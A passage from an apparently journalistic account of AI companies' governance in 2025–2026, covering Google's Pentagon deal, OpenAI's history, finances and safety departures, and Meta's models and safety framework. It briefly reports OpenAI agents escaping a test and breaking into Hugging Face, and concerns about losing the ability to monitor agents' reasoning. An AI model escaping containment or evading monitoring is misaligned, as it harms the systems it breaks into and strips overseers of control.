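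Under the contract, Google's models are not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate" human oversight, and "should not be used" for either. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, does not think this binds the Pentagon. In a post quoted in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, he wrote that "should not" expresses a wish, while "shall not" would have created an obligation. On that reading, Google could not claim a breach of contract if the Pentagon ignored the sentence.

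The exception for human oversight weakens the limit further. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, says that "appropriate" oversight does not necessarily require a person to be involved between identifying a target and ordering fire, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

Another clause denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Bullock reads this as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that got in the way of a lawful purpose. Legal experts told Nolan that American law lets agencies buy personal data from commercial brokers and have AI combine it into detailed profiles, which amounts to mass surveillance.

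OpenAI's terms look somewhat stricter. The company says it kept full control of its safety systems, and Bullock thought its contract gave some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance. But OpenAI has published only a small part of the contract, and other clauses may undermine the guarantee.

Anthropic's earlier restrictions were also hard to enforce. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. The restrictions were contractually binding, however, so Anthropic could have sued over a violation if it had found out.

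A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that today's language models are too large and slow to run inside a drone. The researcher worried about the precedent, because later, more capable models may go to the Pentagon on the same terms.

### The protests inside Google

On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse. Many worked at DeepMind, and more than 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The signers argued that Google's representatives could not find out what the military did with the models on classified networks, so the only safe course was to reject all classified work. Anthropic was willing to work on classified networks under two binding limits, but the signers' objection would apply even to a well-drafted contract.

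Google did not announce the deal internally, and many employees learned of it from news stories shared in group chats. One DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly assured staff that Google would not give in to the Pentagon. A later memo told employees that the company "proudly" worked with the military.

Three DeepMind employees have since explained publicly why they resigned:

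- Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety, left on 9 June. His contract proposal had gone nowhere, and he had hoped that Dean would threaten to leave, since losing him would badly damage Gemini. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic but stayed until August, and nothing public connects his departure with the contract.
- Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist, resigned in October. He told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and only limited sight of them, as IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports.
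- Sofia Liguori, a London engineer who used machine learning to route electricity through power grids, resigned the same month. She objected to Google's work for Israel as well as to the Pentagon deal. In HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* she locates the danger in people's decisions to use these systems without limits, rather than in machines that turn on humanity. She also wished that staff had gone on strike.

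Unlike the 2018 protest, this one failed, although many of the complaints were the same. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Layoffs across the industry had also weakened employees' bargaining position. The letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures, far fewer than the Maven petition.

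Some of the London staff turned to trade unions. In a ballot, 98 per cent voted to join the Communication Workers Union and Unite, according to Stan (2026). They want a commitment not to build technology whose primary purpose is to cause harm, an independent ethics body, and the right to refuse work on moral grounds, according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. DeepMind's founders wanted a similar independent body from Google a decade earlier.

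Google declined in May to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered mediated talks. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles such disputes in Britain, for a ballot of about 1,000 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). At the start of December they were still waiting for the vote. A win would have less effect on military work than the organisers hope, because British law requires an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays when the committee imposes recognition. Google could still refuse to discuss its military contracts.

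### Google's defence

Google says it reviews public-sector contracts against its principles, which still call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Its spokeswoman Jenn Crider told the New York Times in April that Google was proud to be part of a "broad consortium" of companies supporting national security. She said it remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The reviews sometimes have an effect, and even Turner acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a military drone contract in 2026.

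Google also has a reasonable principle on its side, which is that elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters and courts for how they fight. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. If that is so, a binding clause would have restricted the military little in practice, and its objection was to a supplier having any say at all.

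Hassabis and Manyika argue in their post that democracies should lead in AI, and the argument can be extended to weapons. Authoritarian states will put AI into their armed forces whatever Google does, so if the best developers refuse to help, democratic armies will fight with worse systems. That is a good reason to work with the military, but it does not determine the terms. The Pentagon used Claude for well over a year under Anthropic's restrictions, and government customers gave the company only positive feedback on the model's performance. The ban then deprived the American military of one of the strongest models available.

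### Rivals, government pressure or revenue

Google removed its weapons pledge in February 2025, eleven months before Hegseth's order on "any lawful use" and before the Pentagon had threatened any AI developer, so government pressure cannot fully explain the decision. Trump had just returned to office, though, and Google may have anticipated what his administration would want. Rivals' behaviour fits the timing better. OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, Meta had opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November, and intelligence agencies were already using Claude. By early 2025 Google had the strictest public promise of the large developers. In its post, Google gave competition as the reason for the change, but it mainly described competition between countries.

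Revenue is a weak explanation for the 2026 contract if Google's deal is about the size of Anthropic's, which was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. Alphabet plans to invest $205 billion in 2026. In 2018, when it was a smaller company, Google walked away from a contract worth up to $10 billion. It also said then that it lacked some of the necessary security certifications, so the episode does not prove that principle outweighed money. The larger commercial risk in 2026 was probably a designation like Anthropic's, which could have driven away cloud customers who do defence work. Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

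That risk came from the government, and it best explains why Google signed when it did. But the threat depended on rivals. Hegseth could punish Anthropic because, as he told Amodei, other vendors were available, and each company that signed made the next refusal less of a problem for the Pentagon. Had OpenAI, xAI and Google all insisted on the same two limits in February, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to compel several of the largest American technology companies at once.

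OpenAI negotiated as the Pentagon was losing Claude and needed a replacement quickly. By late April the Pentagon had other suppliers, and the New York Times had reported in March that some officials doubted Google's reliability because it had abandoned Maven. Google therefore had less bargaining power, which may be why it accepted weaker limits than OpenAI had. It may also have cared less about the limits. Without the text of both contracts or an account of the talks, outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

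Anthropic's refusal hurt the company less than it had feared. The appeals judges noted that its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban. Google could not have known that in April, and it had more to lose because its government business was much larger.

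## OpenAI: founded to counter Google, then financed by Microsoft

OpenAI began as an attempt to prevent Google from being the first to develop AGI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a non-profit holding the technology on the world's behalf. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of correspondence that Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made public.

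Musk had already lost DeepMind to Google. He had also quarrelled over AI with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who, by Musk's account, called him a "specieist" for preferring people to digital minds. OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015, four months after the DeepMind board meeting at SpaceX. Altman planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. DeepMind's founders had wanted similar protection from Google, but OpenAI had no parent company that could refuse it.

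On the morning of OpenAI's launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his researchers "massive counteroffers", so the next day OpenAI raised their salaries by $100,000, to $275,000. The founders had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion, to avoid looking hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others did not give. According to OpenAI (2024), the non-profit received less than $45 million from him and a little over $90 million from other donors.

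### The emails of 2017 and 2018

In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that the laboratory needed ten times as many graphics chips within a month or two. He explained that until recently a large cluster had let a laboratory run many experiments at once but had not made any single large experiment faster, so a university could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to train one model on hundreds of chips together, and Sutskever estimated that the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger than before.

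A month later he estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics chips and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000, which would cost about $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. He thought AGI might eventually take up to $10 billion of hardware.

The founders and Musk agreed that summer to create a for-profit company, then fell out over who would control it. Musk wanted most of the shares, the post of chief executive and initial control of the board. He expected his influence to shrink to about a quarter of a 16-seat board as other investors joined. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, doubted that he would give up control. On 20 September they reminded him that he feared Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and told him that his own plan would let him become a dictator. Musk replied within minutes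 that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to keeping it a non-profit.

In January 2018 Elon Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and suggested that Tesla, his car company, absorb it. He left the board in February. That December he wrote that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. Musk badly underestimated OpenAI, whose ChatGPT caused Google's "code red" four years later, but his forecast had assumed no such change, and he was right about the cost. Three months after the forecast, OpenAI changed its legal structure to raise billions.

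OpenAI (2024) published many of these emails to show that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company, so the selection helps its case. Sutskever's figures for computing are more trustworthy than either side's account of motives, because he wrote them down before anyone was suing. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, as Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*. Musk announced an appeal. He complained that the jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, which is accurate according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

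### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company, OpenAI LP, that could sell stakes to investors while the non-profit's board kept control. Investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and the non-profit would own everything above that. If $I$ is the investment, $c$ the multiple and $R$ what the stake would otherwise have earned, then

$$\text{payout} = \min(R,\ c \times I)$$

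OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. TechCrunch gave the example at the time of a $10 million investment, which could return at most $1 billion. If that stake earned $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the non-profit. Later investors negotiated their own caps, and Altman said in 2021 that these were in "single digits" by then, according to a LessWrong post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

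Only a minority of the company's directors could hold stakes in it, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors also agreed in writing that OpenAI's Charter came before their returns (OpenAI, 2019).

Critics saw a cap of 100 times the investment as hardly a limit. For example, if someone bought in at a valuation of $3 billion, the cap would apply only once OpenAI was worth $300 billion, ignoring the effect of later share sales. OpenAI reached that valuation in March 2025. By then it had already loosened the rule. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, doubling in less than four years.

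### What Microsoft received

Microsoft was a supplier to OpenAI before it became an investor. In 2016 it offered to charge OpenAI $10 million for computing with a list price of $60 million, in return for help promoting its cloud service, Azure. OpenAI had also been renting computing from Google, and in December 2018 Altman told Musk that he was arranging to move it to Microsoft.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and became OpenAI's only cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI, although Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could choose to license nothing. The money did not last, and in October 2020 Altman wrote that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars", according to Internal Tech Emails, a site that publishes court documents. By early 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion. Under the reported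 terms, Microsoft would receive three-quarters of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its money, then 49 per cent until it reached a cap.

One clause protected the original aim. If OpenAI's board decided that the company had built AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to the new technology. Like DeepMind's safety board, this safeguard would take effect only when AGI arrived, so it did not limit what Microsoft could do with earlier models.

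### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four directors who voted to dismiss him were Sutskever, the policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. According to reporting collected in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, directors believed that Altman had misled one of them into thinking that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Sutskever had reportedly listed 20 occasions when he thought Altman had misled executives.

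The quarrel was partly about competition. Altman had objected to a paper Toner co-wrote that compared Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot favourably with OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT. Toner later said the board had learned of that launch from Twitter.

Microsoft had no seat on the board. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. About 95 per cent of employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. An investigation later found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", though the Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

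OpenAI's board had much of what DeepMind's founders had failed to get from Google. It could dismiss the chief executive, and investors could not remove its directors. But it did not control the staff or the money. Microsoft already had a licence to the models and owned the computers that ran them, so it could have continued much of the work without the board if the employees had moved there. The directors also explained very little in public, which made it harder to win over employees. A better-prepared board might have lasted longer but would still have depended on Microsoft for computing.

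### Who owns OpenAI since 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the non-profit would no longer control the company. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, and in October it completed a different restructuring. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, without caps on returns. At the valuation of $500 billion used at the time, the ownership was as follows:

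| Owner | Share | Value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, the renamed non-profit | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

New share sales have since reduced these percentages. The foundation still appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, and the company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety questions. A weakness of this arrangement is that almost the same people sit on both boards, so they would mostly be overruling themselves. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board.

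The foundation gave up its right to everything above the caps on investors' returns in exchange for a fixed 26 per cent share of the company. If the caps had added up to $500 billion, for example, and OpenAI were worth $600 billion, the foundation would have had $100 billion under the old rules and $156 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI were worth $2 trillion, the foundation would have had $1.5 trillion under the old rules and $520 billion under the new ones. The change therefore favoured the foundation if OpenAI did moderately well and investors if it did extremely well, which is the case the caps were designed for.

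OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, as Gioino (2026) noted in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. This is weak evidence about how much testing the company does, but critics could use the old wording as a standard to hold OpenAI to.

Microsoft's terms changed again in April 2026. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft feared that this would breach their contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights but kept a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032 and 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, now up to a limit. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*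 (2026). The new deal also removed the AGI clause, so Brockman's announcement later that year that the AGI era had begun could not affect Microsoft's rights.

### Revenue, losses and new investors

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion, about 50% more than in the second, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to Jin in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. It lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 a quarter earlier. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, gives a larger operating loss of $13.5 billion, probably because the adjusted figure leaves out some costs. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, though the two companies count revenue differently.

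OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. At the end of November it was running at about $50 billion a year, unchanged from two months before and about 20 per cent below the company's target. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that the company expected to use up $45 billion in cash during 2026 and had $130 billion on its balance sheet. At that rate the money would last a little under three years, so OpenAI is in no immediate danger. It plans to go public in 2027.

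OpenAI now has other large backers besides Microsoft. Early in 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank committed $30 billion each. By March the funding round had reached $122 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). In the autumn OpenAI tried to raise at least $30 billion more, then cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. It had received about $11 billion by 6 November.

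Much of this money goes back to Microsoft. It recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI still owed it $6 billion at the end of June, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). *Microsoft revela receita de US$ 10 bilhões com OpenAI em um trimestre* (TecStudio, 2026) reports that in October Microsoft disclosed about $10 billion from OpenAI in one quarter, nearly 11 per cent of its total revenue. If that was the July to September quarter, OpenAI's business with Microsoft was about as large as its entire income from customers, and investors had to pay for nearly everything else.

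### Microsoft's own superintelligence team

An earlier contract with OpenAI had barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI by itself. The October 2025 agreement lifted that restriction, and within days Microsoft announced a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Suleyman had co-founded the start-up Inflection AI with Reid Hoffman in 2022, and Microsoft hired him and most of Inflection's staff in 2024.

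He describes the aim as "humanist superintelligence", meaning powerful systems that stay under human control and serve particular purposes, such as medical diagnosis. In December 2025 he said that Microsoft would abandon a system that threatened to escape human control. While at DeepMind he had pressed Google for a board with outside members to enforce promises like this, but at Microsoft he runs an in-house division and reports to Nadella, who could overrule him.

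The team makes Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI, whose deal with Amazon likewise reduces its reliance on Microsoft. The team also adds another well-funded developer to the race, although OpenAI's founders had hoped to bring the best researchers together.

### The promise to stop competing

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI. When it created the capped-profit company in 2019, it went further and said it was willing to merge with such an organisation, even if investors received little or nothing. In 2023 it still presented the Charter promise and the profit cap together as protection against racing.

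The promise was always hard to reconcile with the rest of the Charter, in which OpenAI said that it had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence. It also left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was safe enough and close enough. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, is an obvious candidate now that its best model leads some rankings, but OpenAI could still have refused to apply the promise on either ground.

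Altman's principles of April 2026 omit OpenAI's 2018 promise to step aside, and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer do so. On his blog that month, Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued for sharing it so widely that nobody holds the ring. That is a reason for having several strong developers, whereas the 2018 promise would have left one fewer. In November he proposed that laboratories agree on limits together, which would not require OpenAI to give way alone.

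### Twenty per cent of what?

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a Superalignment team under Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike to find out, within four years, how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the compute "secured to date", over four years. This wording fixed the amount at the mid-2023 level, although Transformer describes it as a fifth of the company's total compute.

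The difference is large in a company that grows quickly. Suppose OpenAI's compute tripled each year, as its spending has, and the team received the same amount annually, equal to a fifth of the 2023 level. The team's share would have fallen from 20 per cent in the first year to 6.7 per cent in the second, 2.2 per cent in the third and 0.7 per cent in the fourth, without OpenAI breaking the literal terms of its promise.

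OpenAI apparently did not keep even that promise. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received close to the promised amount. OpenAI closed the team that month, ten months after creating it, and said it would spread the work across its research. It has not published how much compute the team received.

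Transformer counted eight safety-minded employees who had recently left. One of them, the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company. OpenAI had reportedly dismissed two others for alleged leaks.

John Schulman, a co-founder who led work on alignment (making models act as people intend), went to Anthropic in August 2024, and the safety lead Lilian Weng left in November. OpenAI also changed the head of its Preparedness team, which tracks catastrophic risks, twice in less than a year, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* recounts. Not everybody left in protest; the second of those heads, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, moved to a healthcare project inside OpenAI. The number of departures also leaves out the people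 who stayed and the replacements OpenAI hired. Leike's complaint is better evidence, because he had managed the team and said specifically what it lacked.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate from its offices for six days, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. They were staff from METR, an independent evaluator, and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Their main technical contact was Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher. In early October it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

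OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing material with an outside organisation and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not publish the details.

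The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces statements in which the researchers give a different account. Korbak said that communicating with METR was part of his job, and that a manager told him he was fired for how he had done it, without giving examples or putting anything in writing. He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property, and the three said he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. They wrote to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking openly.

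All three had publicly criticised OpenAI or the pace of AI development and kept their jobs. In the week the dismissals became public, OpenAI also cancelled the launch of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, which suggests that it does not always ignore safety when safety conflicts with its other interests. However, OpenAI chose not to describe the breach in general terms, though it could have done so without revealing any secret. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but this reflects OpenAI's reputation and is not evidence about what the three did. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in less troublesome employees.

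### Competition or the need for capital

OpenAI's lawyers told the court in 2026 that the company had restructured because it had to compete with Google DeepMind. The 2017 emails partly support this. They also show that Sutskever thought AGI needed enormous computing power whoever else was trying to build it, so OpenAI would have needed more than donations even without a rival.

OpenAI's founders decided to spend on computing as early as possible because Google already had the machines. In the same email, Sutskever predicted that AI hardware would become ten times faster every year for four or five years. By that forecast, if chip prices stayed the same, computing that cost $10 billion in 2017 would have cost about $1 billion a year later and $100 million the year after. The forecast proved far too optimistic, but the founders were working from it, and without competitors they could have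 waited for the price to fall.

OpenAI removed its profit cap more to raise capital than to respond to competitors. SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round in 2025 that could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause in a deal that gave OpenAI access to Amazon's customers and secured Microsoft's licence. Investors asked for both changes, and no competitor's model forced them, but OpenAI would have needed less of their money if it had not been trying to outspend Google.

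Competition better explains what happened to the 20 per cent pledge. OpenAI made it when ChatGPT was far ahead of Google's Bard, and the company still led when its safety researchers were short of compute. Chips that the Superalignment team used could not serve ChatGPT's customers or train the next model. More capital would have bought more chips, but OpenAI's product and research teams would have had a use for those too, as long as the company wanted to keep its lead.

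## Meta: from an open research laboratory to a superintelligence division

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, already had an AI laboratory when it lost DeepMind to Google. Mark Zuckerberg had announced the laboratory in December 2013, a month before the sale, with Yann LeCun in charge. Facebook's advertising revenue funded it, so unlike OpenAI it never had to look for investors. For most of its first ten years, it was also under little pressure to produce anything Facebook could sell.

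### A university department with a corporate budget

The F in the laboratory's name, FAIR, first stood for Facebook and now stands for "Fundamental". LeCun kept his professorship at New York University while he ran the laboratory, and he hired people who wanted to keep working as academics. They published their papers and gave away their code. OpenAI and many other competitors adopted one of their releases, PyTorch, a set of tools for building neural networks.

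LeCun did not think AGI was near, and he dismissed warnings that AI might wipe out humanity, a danger that DeepMind's Shane Legg raised with job applicants. LeCun also doubted that large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text, would lead to human-level intelligence. He argued that predicting text does not teach a system how the physical world behaves or how to plan, and he wanted systems that learn from video to predict what will happen next. If he is right, the companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on larger language models will not reach AGI that way.

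### Why Meta gave Llama away

In February 2023 FAIR offered Llama, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and retrain it.

A product group inside Meta built Llama 2 and all later versions, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter on the software industry. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, and most businesses could use it for free. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, a condition that affected only a few of Meta's largest competitors.

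Meta could afford to give Llama away because it earns nearly all its money from advertising. OpenAI sells access to its models, so a good free model takes customers from OpenAI and costs Meta almost no sales. Zuckerberg wrote in a 2024 essay that he also expected outside developers to make Llama cheaper to run, as they had with server designs Facebook published. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI the way its apps depend on Apple's phones. According to Fortune (2025), he presented open release as a way to keep power from concentrating in a few companies, but said on a podcast that it might stop being safe if capabilities changed significantly.

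Meta's competitors benefited both from the free release of Llama and from the people who had built it. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two of the researchers behind the first version, left within months to co-found Mistral, a Paris company that also releases its models' weights. Giving Llama away worked as a strategy only while developers preferred it to other free models, and by early 2025 many of them preferred the free models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek.

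### Llama 4 and the hiring campaign of 2025

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Fortune (2025) called it a flop, citing complaints that included a rushed release and possibly inflated test results. Meta had entered a specially tuned version in LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and that version came second. The version that developers could download ranked far lower. LeCun later told the Financial Times that Meta had "fudged" the results a little. In June, Fortune (2025) reported in a separate article that Meta still had not released Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, which it had previewed in April.

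That month Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, whose contractors write and label training data. Most reports put the price at $14.3 billion, while The Pragmatic Engineer gives $14.8 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, then 28, became Meta's chief AI officer. Zuckerberg placed the company's AI work, including FAIR, in a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs and began personally recruiting researchers from competitors.

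Sam Altman said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people could expect such sums, and not as signing bonuses. The New York Times reported one package of about $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher.

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division, many of them at FAIR, but spared Wang's new team. LeCun announced his departure the next month and founded a company to pursue his own approach.

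### How much the researchers cost

Meta's capital spending, most of it on data centres and chips, was $72.2 billion in 2025. In January 2026 the company forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for that year. Suppose it hired 50 researchers at an average of $200 million each over four years, which is probably too generous. In millions of dollars, their annual pay as a share of the 2025 figure would be

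$$\frac{50 \times 200 / 4}{72{,}200} = \frac{2{,}500}{72{,}200} \approx 3.5\%$$

The share falls to 2 per cent when measured against the midpoint of the 2026 forecast. Deitke's reported package comes to $62.5 million a year, equal to less than eight hours of Meta's 2025 capital budget.

On these figures, the researchers would cover their cost if they made Meta's equipment 3.5 per cent more productive. In practice the gain would have to be larger, because much of the equipment runs Facebook, Instagram and their advertising. If only a fifth of the spending went on developing AI models, the researchers would have to make that fifth about 17 per cent more productive. That is still plausible, since one failed flagship model can waste months of work on thousands of chips.

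The Scale AI deal cost much more, about a fifth of Meta's capital spending for 2025, although Meta received shares that may keep some of their value. Prices had also risen since Google bought DeepMind for $650 million, a sum that would have covered fewer than three pay packages like Deitke's in 2025.

### The Muse models

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, argued that a frontier model needs data, talent and compute, and that Meta was the only cloud-scale company on course to be world class in all three. It thought Meta could well overtake Google within six months.

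Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*). Fortune (2026) reported that Meta kept the weights private and used this small model to test its new methods before building larger models. Version 1.3 followed on 2 September, in a week when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also made major announcements (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026).

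Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full came out in October. At launch they scored 52 and 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gave Muse Wonder only 44. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65, and Google's best model scores 60. Artificial Analysis sometimes revises its tests, which could account for Muse Wonder's drop. But Opus 5.5 stood at 59 in November, so any revision would have had to lower Muse Wonder's score sharply while barely affecting Opus's.

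Muse Ember, Meta's cheap model, may suit the company's business better than Muse Wonder. On the index, Ember scores 36 and costs $0.14 per task, while Wonder costs $6.95. Meta's apps have 3.6 billion users, and Zuckerberg has promised them free or affordable AI. Running one such task a day for every user would cost about $500 million a day with Ember and $25 billion with Wonder. Most people's questions are far easier than the tasks on the index, but the comparison shows why Meta cares so much about cost.

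### Meta's safety framework

Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025. It announced a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* on the day it released Muse Spark. The new version covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and, for the first time, loss of control. Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability.

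For each kind of risk, Meta's staff describe how a catastrophe might come about. In one scenario, a small group with little training gets enough scientific help to make a known weapon. Testers then examine the model, usually before safeguards are added, and judge how much it would contribute to such a scenario.

If the contribution would be substantial, Meta rates the model "high" and may release it only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate". It rates a model "critical" if continuing to develop it could itself contribute to a catastrophe, or if releasing it would uniquely enable one that no safeguard can prevent. In 2025 Meta said it would stop developing a model rated critical, but now it may continue if the risks are "within acceptable levels". That condition is harder for outsiders to check than whether work has stopped, because only Meta can say which levels it accepts.

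Under the framework, either the chief AI officer, Wang, or the director of alignment and risk, who works under him, decides whether to release a model. Wang is also responsible for building the models. In August 2026 Zuckerberg announced that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria and review whether each release met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). The directors are from outside the AI division, but Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes and can replace them. DeepMind's proposed nine-member board would have had the same weakness.

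### Meta's grades and its reply

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes grades for the main developers. A panel of experts awards them on the basis of public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Meta came last in the first edition, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, and has improved since:

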